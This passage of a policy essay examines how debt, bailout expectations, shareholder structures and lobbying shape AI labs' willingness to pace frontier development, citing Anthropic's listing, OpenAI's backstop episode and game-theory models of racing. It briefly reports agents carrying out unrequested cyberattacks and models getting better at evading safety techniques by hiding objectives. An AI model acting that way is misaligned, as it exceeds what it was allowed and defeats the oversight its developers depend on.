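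Bernanke's definition is about *sudden* liquidation, which is much less common outside finance. A bank's customers can withdraw their money overnight, so the bank may have no time for an orderly bankruptcy. An airline can keep flying for years under court protection. An AI lab is probably more like an airline, though its staff and customers could leave much faster than an airline's.

Even if a company is too big to fail, the government can slow its technology. A rescue keeps the company open or pays its creditors, and neither requires the company to train more capable models. In the earlier example of a one-gigawatt site, a training pause left the owner with enough income from inference to repay its lenders, so nobody would have needed a rescue. A slowdown threatens a company's survival only if the company depends on fast growth to pay its bills. This applies most to OpenAI, which in late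 2025 did not expect to make a profit until 2030, and to Oracle, which depends on OpenAI's payments.

### The November 2025 backstop episode

OpenAI had asked for federal help before critics accused it of wanting a bailout. According to Warren, the company wrote to the White House science office in March 2025 supporting tax credits and loans for companies building AI infrastructure. In October it asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers. It also recommended grants, loans and loan guarantees for US manufacturers, including makers of power grid equipment.

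On November 5, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal interviewer that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would make it possible to finance data center chips. A backstop is a government promise to cover losses or guarantee debt. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar replied, "Exactly." The Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors corporate influence on government, also quoted her as saying that a backstop could "really drop the cost" of the financing. Later that day, Friar said that the word "backstop" had muddied the point and that OpenAI was not seeking one.

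The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI does "not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters." He added that if the company made mistakes it couldn't fix, "we should fail," and other companies would continue to serve customers. But he said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States.

Sacks, then at the White House, responded the same day: "There will be no federal bailout of AI." He reasoned that the country had at least five frontier AI companies, so if one failed, others would take its place. On November 7, Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that unnamed officials had no plans to consider the idea.

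Warren wrote to Sacks and to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, on November 18, asking them to promise not to use taxpayers' money to prop up AI companies at the expense of working people. Sacks still hadn't replied by January 28, 2026, when Warren wrote to Altman. She pointed out that Altman had ruled out guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers but not for the industry as a whole, and that OpenAI would benefit from industry-wide guarantees too. She also asked how much interest a guarantee would save the company.

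The administration had clearly refused a bailout. But Bernanke warned in 2010 that investors would not believe such refusals on their own, because few governments will accept an economic disaster if a rescue would cost less. Sacks himself warned of a recession later in the same month as the refusal, and a future government could use that kind of warning to justify a bailout.

### Federal support since the refusal

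The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues in *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* that the government has already started bailing the industry out. Its examples include federal investments in AI companies, tax breaks for data centers and help with selling AI abroad. Calling this a bailout is a stretch, because AI Now defines the term as support that prevents a collapse, and most of this support went to companies that were not about to fail.

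The US government has supported the AI industry with several measures, none of which commits it to repaying a lab's debts. A tax law passed in July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in its first year. That same month, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up financial support for large data center projects, which could include loans and loan guarantees. In August 2025, the government converted about $9 billion of grants and other awards into a stake of roughly 10% in the chip maker Intel.

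In 2026 the discussion moved to government shareholdings in the labs. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that the president had named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI as possible investments. Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. By early July, OpenAI was in preliminary talks about giving the government 5% of the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held no such talks.

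The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) that companies offering the government free shares expect to get back more than they give, because the government will adopt policies that protect its investment. He compares this to Norway, where the government's dependence on companies it invests in has held back climate action. Norway is a mixed example, because it has taxed carbon emissions from offshore oil and gas production since 1991 but has continued to open new fields. A government that owns part of an industry may accept rules that cost the industry money but be slower to accept rules that would shrink it.

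The government would lose little money. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion. In the simple share-price model used earlier, a three-year training pause would reduce that by 17%, or $8.5 billion, which is about 0.1% of annual federal spending. The stake might matter more politically, especially if the government had promised voters a dividend from it.

PYMNTS's *US Treasury Report Warns AI Bubble Could Trigger Economic Shockwaves* (2026) describes a draft Treasury report from July on the risks to the economy if AI repeats the dot-com bubble. After markets fell in November, the Revolving Door Project renewed its call for Democrats to rule out public money for the industry under any circumstances (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026).

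### How an expected rescue would encourage more building

Lenders charge risky borrowers extra interest to make up for the losses they expect. If a rescue would repay them in full, the extra interest is roughly:

*Extra interest = yearly chance of default × share of the loan lost × (1 − chance of rescue)*

Suppose the owner of the one-gigawatt site, which borrowed $35 billion, has a 5% chance of defaulting each year, and its lenders would lose 60% of the loan in a default. If the lenders see no chance of a rescue, they need about three percentage points of extra interest to cover this risk. If they see a 50% chance of a rescue, they need only 1.5 points, which saves the owner about $525 million a year. The expected help makes the site cheaper to finance even though the government hasn't paid or promised anything.

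Some sites that were not worth building at the higher interest rate then become profitable on paper. The more companies borrow to build them, the more damage a collapse would do and the more reason the government would have to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard, in which people take bigger risks because someone else will bear part of the losses.

The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the classic example. Investors assumed the government would cover the companies' debts, although the law didn't require it to. As a result, the companies borrowed cheaply and held little capital to absorb losses. The government took control of both in September 2008.

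A rescue promise would also give the government a reason to oppose some slowdowns. If it had guaranteed the site's loans, a full shutdown could cost taxpayers up to $35 billion. A training pause would cost them nothing as long as the owner could still pay its lenders. A guarantee therefore gives officials a reason to keep inference running. Owning shares in a lab would give them a reason to want it to grow, so a government that wanted to keep the option of a training pause would be better off guaranteeing some debt instead.

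There is little sign so far that lenders to AI companies expect a government rescue. That expectation would be easiest to detect in the borrowing rates of financially weak companies, and CoreWeave's unsecured notes yield 18%. Lenders would probably accept a lower rate if they widely believed the government would repay them. The largest hyperscalers borrow at rates close to the government's, but their profits are enough to explain that.

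Lenders have also sought guarantees from private companies such as Meta, Broadcom and Nvidia. They would need these guarantees less if they were counting on the Treasury. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt rose in late 2025. The refusals in November may have disappointed investors, but Oracle's heavy borrowing at the time could also explain the rise.

Researchers have better evidence on banks because they can compare large ones with small ones. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office found that the largest banks had borrowed more cheaply than smaller ones during the financial crisis, but that this advantage had since shrunk or reversed. A similar comparison would be difficult for AI because there are few labs and their finances are very different.

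### Benefits from only seeming too big to fail

In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, an essay written shortly after Friar's remark, AI politics writer Leicht argues that OpenAI doesn't need a bailout to benefit from the idea of one. Leicht thinks the idea makes nervous lenders and business partners more willing to sign deals. Leicht also sees a political benefit, because AI companies that need favorable decisions on permits, power and copyright can warn that withdrawing government support would crash the stock market.

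Leicht gives three reasons why OpenAI looks too big to fail. AI drives much of the stock market's rise, and presidents don't want to preside over a crash. OpenAI's deals give other companies and foreign governments a reason to speak up for it. And many officials consider AI strategically vital. Sacks answered that the country needs AI but not any particular company. Leicht doubts that the government could protect AI while letting OpenAI fail, because the failure might also scare investors away from OpenAI's rivals.

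The political benefit is the most relevant to a slowdown, because the warning can influence officials even if no company needs a rescue. The recession warnings from Sacks and Fink can influence officials in much the same way.

But Leicht is skeptical that OpenAI could actually get a bailout, for three reasons:

- Governments rescue companies for their jobs or their strategic value. Carmakers employed many people in Michigan, an important state in elections, and Lockheed was a major defense supplier when the government guaranteed its loans in 1971. OpenAI has relatively few employees, mostly in California, and a crash would make people doubt its strategic importance.
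- Much of the money is in contracts for things that don't exist yet, and other companies could use the finished data centers.
- AI is unpopular, so politicians would pay a price for rescuing it.

A year later, the second reason is weaker, because companies have finished many more data centers and lenders have more money in them. The third still looks strong. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, by the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, notes that the bailouts after the last financial crisis were unpopular across the political spectrum, and that data centers now face opposition in many communities.

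Leicht thinks the government should take on some of the financial risk of building AI, though he is not arguing for a slowdown, and worries that OpenAI's talk of a backstop will discredit such support. After Friar's remark, critics began to treat even OpenAI's ordinary tax proposals as requests for a bailout. Companies that invoke the threat of collapse could therefore make it harder for themselves to get government support.

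### Rescues that came with stricter rules

The largest US banks received both a rescue and tougher regulation. In 2008 the government injected capital into them and guaranteed some of their debts. Two years later Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which led to stricter capital rules and regular stress tests. American Banker's *Bernanke Too Big to Fail Era Must Come to a Close* reports that large banks also had to write "living wills" (plans for winding themselves up safely), that regulators gained the power to close a failing financial giant in an orderly way, and that the law limited the Fed's power to make emergency loans to companies that aren't banks.

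These rules did not end rescues. *No More Bailouts*, from PERI, an economics institute at the University of Massachusetts, points out that regulators guaranteed uninsured deposits after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. Congress had loosened the rules for banks of that size five years earlier, an example of how rules adopted after a crisis can weaken as memories of it fade.

The Federal Reserve's cap on the growth of Wells Fargo, one of the four largest US banks, is a closer parallel to a training pause. In February 2018, after employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Fed barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. It did so even though regulators considered the bank important to the whole financial system. Wells Fargo stayed open and profitable throughout the cap, which lasted until June 2025. The example is limited because other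 banks could take the business that Wells Fargo turned away. A cap on a single AI lab would likewise move customers to its rivals without doing much to slow AI as a whole.

A rescue can also make a whole industry easier to regulate. In May 2009, while the US government was rescuing General Motors and Chrysler, the major carmakers agreed to much stricter fuel economy standards. Similarly, in Leicht's own historical example, Britain rescued the East India Company in 1773, and Parliament passed a law giving the government more control over it.

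A lab that needed public money would be in a weak position to refuse conditions. The powers Dodd-Frank created are for financial firms, so a large rescue of a lab would probably require new money from Congress, and legislators could demand a training pause or outside testing in return. But a government that rescued a lab to stay ahead of China would be more likely to demand faster progress.

### The government's measures against Anthropic

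In 2026 the US government took action against Anthropic, one of the most valuable AI companies in the world, after it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Trump said in February he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Department of Defense then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

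Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could seriously damage its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases or avoid the company.

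Investors came to value Anthropic at close to $1 trillion during 2026, but that did not make the government back down. So financial size alone doesn't protect a lab from officials who are angry with it. But this doesn't show that the same officials could easily slow AI. They were punishing a company for restricting the use of its models, and the order to agencies did not stop Anthropic from training new ones or selling them to businesses. The action also threatened only one company's sales and stood to benefit its competitors, whereas a training pause would affect every lab at once.

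### Public ownership and protection without a rescue

Some critics want the government to take over failing labs instead of rescuing their owners. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose turning the two companies into public agencies if investors abandon them. Research teams would work like national laboratories, and local or regional bodies would run the data centers like electric utilities. Executives and investors would get no generous payout. *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, similarly argues that any public bailout should mean public ownership.

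Nationalization would let the government set the pace of development. Schneier and Sanders want the government to limit the resources used for training according to their cost and benefit to the public, and to give up the goal of replacing humans with artificial general intelligence. But the government could choose to go faster, as it did when it built the atomic bomb. The proposal would help people who want a slowdown only if they won the argument about what public labs should do.

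If the government took over OpenAI and Anthropic, its budget might force a slower pace anyway. Schneier and Sanders put federal spending on research and development at $200 billion. Warren estimated in January that OpenAI's commitments averaged roughly $175 billion a year, and Anthropic owes about $70.7 billion for the year after September 2026. Together, the two labs' bills would exceed all federal research and development spending. The government would have to renegotiate their contracts, find far more money or train less, and the suppliers' lenders could still suffer losses.

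Other proposals would let the companies fail but protect the public. *Brace for Impact*, a joint report by the Open Markets Institute and the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, identifies weaknesses in the financial system that could turn an AI crash into a wider crisis. It proposes steps policymakers can take to limit the damage and keep ordinary people from bearing the costs.

*After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt University report, argues that Congress should prepare reforms now, because legislators in a crisis rush to act and shelve anything that takes time to design. It proposes wider unemployment insurance and a public cloud built from stranded data centers (those that have lost much of their value early). It also calls for an AI version of the Glass-Steagall Act, the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from most securities dealing. Separating the parts of the AI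 business could make one company's failure less likely to bring down others.

Some of this preparation would also make a deliberate slowdown easier. An electrician who loses work on a data center needs the same unemployment insurance whether the cause is a crash or a construction moratorium. If that support were already in place, officials would have less reason to protect AI companies for their workers' sake.

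## Shareholders, staff equity and stock listings inside the labs

A lab could also slow down without a government order. Its directors would then have to answer to its owners and would need the cooperation of employees, who often own shares too. If financial exposure makes labs race, the pressure should be easiest to find among these owners and employees.

### How investors can influence a lab's pace

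Shareholders with enough votes can elect directors who want the lab to move faster, but at several frontier developers outside shareholders don't have enough. In 2025 Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg held about 60% at Meta.

Investors have more influence when a lab needs money, because they can refuse to buy new shares, or pay less for them, if they think the lab is falling behind. This matters most for OpenAI, which has very high costs and did not expect to make a profit for years, and much less for a lab with plenty of cash.

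Share-based pay gives employees a similar interest. In the simple share-price model used earlier, a researcher who owns $1 million of shares would lose about $60,000 if the labs agreed to pause training for one year, and about $170,000 if they agreed to pause for three. If only one lab paused, its shares could fall much further, and rivals could lure its staff away with shares that were still rising.

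Shareholders can also sue, but US courts rarely overrule directors who made an informed business decision without a conflict of interest, so a lawsuit over a short delay would probably fail. A company would face greater legal risk if it told investors to expect steady releases while secretly planning a pause.

A buyer might try to take over a lab and replace its leaders. In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, and the board refused. Musk said he wanted OpenAI to focus more on safety, so a takeover would not necessarily speed up a lab's AI development.

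### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a company with outside investors, who had no vote on the board. Microsoft, which had promised about $13 billion, heard about the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

Altman returned within five days. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

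The employees stood to lose a lot of money because the crisis put a planned sale of their shares in doubt. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead the purchase at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. An employee who expected $2 million from the sale might have received nothing if OpenAI had collapsed. The sale went ahead after Altman returned. Microsoft also had leverage over OpenAI because it supplied the company's computing and, as the news site Semafor reported at the time, had handed over only a fraction of its promised investment.

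It is hard to say how much the money mattered. The directors gave staff almost no explanation, many employees were loyal to Altman, and Microsoft's offer meant they risked little by threatening to leave. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, voted for the dismissal and then signed the employees' letter.

According to OpenAI's summary of a later review by the law firm WilmerHale, the board's decision to fire Sam Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The crisis is good evidence that employees and a business partner can overturn a board's decision without a vote. It is much less clear whether they would do the same over a pause that the board had carefully explained.

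OpenAI has since restructured. Under an October 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general, its directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. This gives them legal freedom to slow down, but employees could still leave if they did.

### Anthropic's calls for restraint before its listing

Anthropic was preparing for a possible public share sale when it called for an option to slow or pause frontier AI development. On June 1, 2026, three days before that call, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent a draft registration statement to the market regulator, giving it "the option to go public" after a review.

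On September 12 the company's chief executive went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that labs had to slow the rate at which they improved their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research sharply since about the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He thought an extra year or two for safety work, before models reached critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk.

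Amodei's plan had three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to Anthropic's work, and it was the only step Anthropic committed to on its own. In the second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third was an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei argued that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage."

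Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it made this proposal, and was preparing for its listing by promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf mainly objects to letting AI companies regulate themselves. But if Anthropic was ahead, it might also have had a financial reason to want pacing. A limit on every lab's speed would protect the leader's advantage, whereas a cap on how capable models can be would erode it, because the leader would reach the cap first and the others could catch up.

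Other lab leaders soon supported the idea of pacing, including Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. On September 29, five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia signed the first industry-wide agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and doesn't address how fast they develop AI (Gan, 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*).

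Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, and its shares began trading on November 19. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, puts the proceeds at $81 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering.

### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity."

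The company has five main classes of shares, and three of them exist only to distribute control:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Investors in the public offering | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mostly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of votes on general matters | None |
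| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Even voting together, the Class A shareholders would lose to the founders' single Class F share. They also couldn't replace most of the board, because the Trust chooses the majority. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company and to know about fields such as AI safety and national security. A hostile bidder would face the same barriers, so neither a shareholder revolt nor a takeover is a realistic way to speed Anthropic up.

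Shareholders could sue, but they would be unlikely to win. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue over whether its directors balanced their duties properly if they together own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough. But the court would normally defer to directors who were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision a sensible person could support.

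These rules allow Anthropic to slow down but don't require it to. The directors could decide that staying ahead serves humanity best, and members of the public who disagreed would have no right to sue under the balancing rule. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

So the final say may lie with people who have a lot of their own money in the company. Fortune reported in October that the founders had pledged to give away 80% of their equity and could do so without losing their votes. The pledge reduces what they would personally lose from a slowdown, though a slowdown would still leave less money for the causes they plan to support. Their control ends if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

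The structure also doesn't free Anthropic from having to pay its computing suppliers, whatever its shareholders think. The company still has to compete for staff with rivals that offer valuable shares of their own.

### What the prospectus told investors

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's warnings to investors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. Nolan describes one warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and another that no insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from the worst accidents. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives.

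Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. These may also make slowing down easier, because a shareholder who had received 94 pages of them would struggle to argue that a delay for safety was a surprise.

Mowshowitz is more critical of the filing. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. The listing may therefore have changed how Anthropic talked about slowing down, even if it didn't change any decision.

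According to Mowshowitz, outside evaluators are the only part of pacing that Anthropic will take on without the rest of the industry. The filing also puts recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors, at the core of the business plan. Mowshowitz says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. That gives the company a competitive reason to go fast, but the plan is also a promise to investors. Amodei had named the same process as a danger six weeks earlier.

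### The six-week delay

On November 30, eleven days after the listing, Anthropic slowed down on its own. It had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but said the company would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible.

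Anthropic delayed the release of its next model to protect it from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. The company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

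Anthropic announced a six-week training delay less than two weeks after listing, which is evidence against a strict reading of the prospectus. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A board under intense pressure from new shareholders would probably have avoided announcing such a delay so soon.

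But the delay was also cheap compared with a real pause. In the share-price model, freezing profits for six weeks lowers a company's value by about 0.8%, or $8 billion for a company worth $1 trillion. The cost could be higher for Anthropic because it is growing much faster than the model assumes, but it could keep selling its existing AI models and use spare computing capacity to serve customers. It had also just raised more money than any company before it, so it did not need to please investors to pay its bills.

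Amodei proposed that the law require labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Acting alone, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. The difference is consistent with the idea that fear of rivals limits voluntary restraint.

Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic has sometimes done this but notes that it has not always done so. Mowshowitz also questions the company's strategy of leading the industry so that others copy its safety practices. Anthropic's lead encourages rivals to go faster as well as to be more careful, and Mowshowitz considers its current safety standards far too low to justify speeding rivals up.

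### Employees who ask for a slower pace

Employees don't always defend the value of their shares. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes it as urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

Many of the signers presumably hold shares or options, since labs commonly include them in staff pay. If so, their signatures show that owning equity doesn't prevent people from supporting restraint in public. But they gave up far less by signing than they would by accepting a pause, and developing tools for pacing would not by itself slow anyone down. It would be stronger evidence if employees backed a specific delay that reduced the value of their own shares.

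Employees can also punish a lab for going too fast. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before its listing, some because they thought it was pushing the industry toward recursive self-improvement. On the day trading began, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, where a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that rivals tend to adopt a practice after hearing that candidates turned them down for lacking it. If so, a lab that relaxed its standards to please shareholders might lose some of the researchers whose work those shareholders are funding.

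### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI made its own proposal the day Anthropic announced its delay. According to The Next Web, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

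OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is when it predicts text:

*Perplexity = 1 ÷ typical probability the model gave to the word that actually came next*

A model that gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance, as a geometric average, has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. An agreement could forbid labs from going below a certain score until they had proved that their safeguards worked.

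Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting perplexity would push labs toward reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn from rewards for completing tasks.

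If Kaplan is right, a perplexity limit might do little to reduce spending, because labs could use the same chips for reinforcement learning. Landlords and lenders would then have little reason to object, but the limit would not slow AI very much either. Still, OpenAI made its proposal even though it relies on outside money much more than Anthropic does. Fear of investors evidently didn't stop it from discussing limits in public, though neither company has signed one.

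### Did investors punish Anthropic?

Anthropic was not publicly traded in June or September, so it had no share price that could move in response to its first two statements. Amazon and Alphabet own stakes in Anthropic, but those stakes are too small a part of either company for their share prices to be good evidence of how investors reacted.

The listing provides some evidence of how investors viewed pacing. By November, they had read about Amodei's pacing proposal and Anthropic's warnings, and they still bought a record amount of shares. EconoTimes reported that trading opened 34% above the offer price. Either investors didn't expect pacing to happen, or they thought Anthropic would be worth a lot anyway.

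After the November 30 announcement, the shares opened roughly 7% higher, according to Nolan. That would be a gain of about $70 billion for a company worth $1 trillion. Mowshowitz estimates that when Anthropic reported disappointing growth in October, prediction markets lowered its expected value by only about 4%.

To measure the effect of an announcement, economists subtract the change that they would have expected anyway:

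*Abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the wider market*

If the market rose 2% that morning and Anthropic's shares usually moved 1.5 times as much as the market, for example, the market would account for three of the seven points. Nobody could estimate that relationship reliably, because the shares had traded on only six days. Rumors had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which might have convinced investors that its technology was further ahead than they had thought. Investors may have liked the essay's proposals for regulation, too.

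The price rise makes it unlikely that the delay horrified investors, but it doesn't prove that they welcomed it. They may have thought that six weeks hardly mattered or that better security would prevent an expensive accident. The price rise also doesn't help much in predicting how they would react to a two-year pause, which would cost far more and might change their view of the whole industry.

Other companies' share prices would help separate these explanations. If investors expected Anthropic to fall behind, shares in its listed rivals should have risen. If they took the delay as a sign that every lab would slow down, shares in chip makers should have fallen.

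### Would labs race without the money?

Labs might race only because they compete with each other, in which case removing their debts, shareholders and supply contracts would make little difference. Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, study a game that has none of these.

In the game, two firms choose at every moment how fast to improve their AI, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, between zero and one. There is no danger while safety research can handle both firms' AI. Once either firm's AI passes that threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk never falls as the leader gets further ahead of safety research.

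Until then, each firm earns profits at this rate:

*Profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)*

Here *α* is how much a firm gains from improving its own AI, and *β* is how much it loses when its rival improves. Development costs nothing, so neither firm has bought chips or borrowed money.

The result depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarizes how dangerous it is to race:

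| Effective hazard | What the firms can end up doing |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Race; they can't sustain permanent pacing |
| Between the two thresholds | Either race or pace together, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pace together; always racing is no longer stable |

The thresholds can be read as the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down. If both firms slow from full speed to the speed of safety research, each gives up (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because it improves less but also loses less to its rival. A leader that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − *g*)*α*, and it avoids danger only until the rival catches up. Competition therefore means that slowing alone costs a firm more than slowing together.

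In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two equally advanced firms would both prefer to slow down together, but neither wants to slow down alone. The example uses *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, which puts the thresholds at 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Measured relative to their initial profits, each firm would earn 0.40 by pacing together but only about 0.34 if both raced. A leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing too.

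In this middle range, cooperation can work if the firms expect any cheating to start a race, but it works less well when they can hide their progress. Suppose a firm secretly races for six months while its rival keeps to the agreed pace. If safety research advances at half of full speed, the cheater gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could help the rival find out sooner, so Anthropic's first voluntary step could also make the later collective steps easier.

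Labs can therefore race even without sunk capital or impatient lenders. But both firms in the game still have a financial motive, since they are trying to maximize future profits. Below the lower threshold, they earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so even a perfectly enforceable agreement wouldn't attract them. They also ignore any harm to the public beyond their own lost profits.

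Financial pressure could also make cooperation harder. Fudenberg and Koh find that patient firms are generally at least as able to sustain pacing as impatient ones, because they care more about dangers that grow over time. A lab with large payments due next year may act like an impatient firm, even if its leaders want to wait.

Gan's model, from the same autumn, estimates how much competition speeds up AI. In it, three labs advance from systems that automate machine learning engineering to systems that outperform human scientists in every field. When the labs race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the share of computing that all three devoted to research, so as to maximize their combined payoff, it would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario, and Gan doesn't present them as forecasts.

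In Gan's model, labs race partly to win a commercial prize and partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates. If the contest for the prize is removed first, that step alone closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The contest's share falls to 65% when Gan averages the results of removing the two causes in either order, and to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 25%.

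These percentages depend on Gan's assumption that racing labs spend half their computing on research. Gan sets the strength of the contest to match that share, so the model attributes to the contest any research spending that its other forces can't explain. Pressure from lenders or shareholders for faster progress could produce the same behavior, and the model can't be used to separate that pressure from the contest.

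Gan also finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all labs. As a rough illustration from the model's numbers, if all three labs finished six weeks later, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 72%. If only one lab did and the others didn't react, it would fall to about 74%.

Labs' response to an agreed limit on pace that binds all of them can help show whether they are racing mainly because of competition or financial exposure. They should welcome the limit if the main cause is competition, and resist it if the main cause is financial exposure. Lab leaders have publicly supported pacing, which suggests competition is the main cause, but this is weak evidence until they accept a limit that requires them to give something up.

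## Lobbying and campaign money

A lab's leaders can endorse slowing AI development in public while its lobbyists work to weaken laws that would require it. Chip makers, cloud companies and investors can also hire lobbyists or fund candidates. US law requires companies to disclose their federal lobbying and much of their campaign spending, so this resistance is easier to measure than most other forms.

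### What it is worth paying to stop a rule

A company that opposes a rule can compare the cost of lobbying with the loss that lobbying might prevent:

*Most worth spending = loss if the rule passes × reduction in the chance that it passes*

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and Congress is considering a three-year training pause. In the simple share-price model used earlier, the pause would reduce the company's value by about 17%, or $170 billion. If lobbying would lower the chance of a pause from 10% to 9%, the company would gain as long as it spent less than $1.7 billion on it.

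| Rule | Loss to a $1 trillion company | Value of cutting the rule's chance by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
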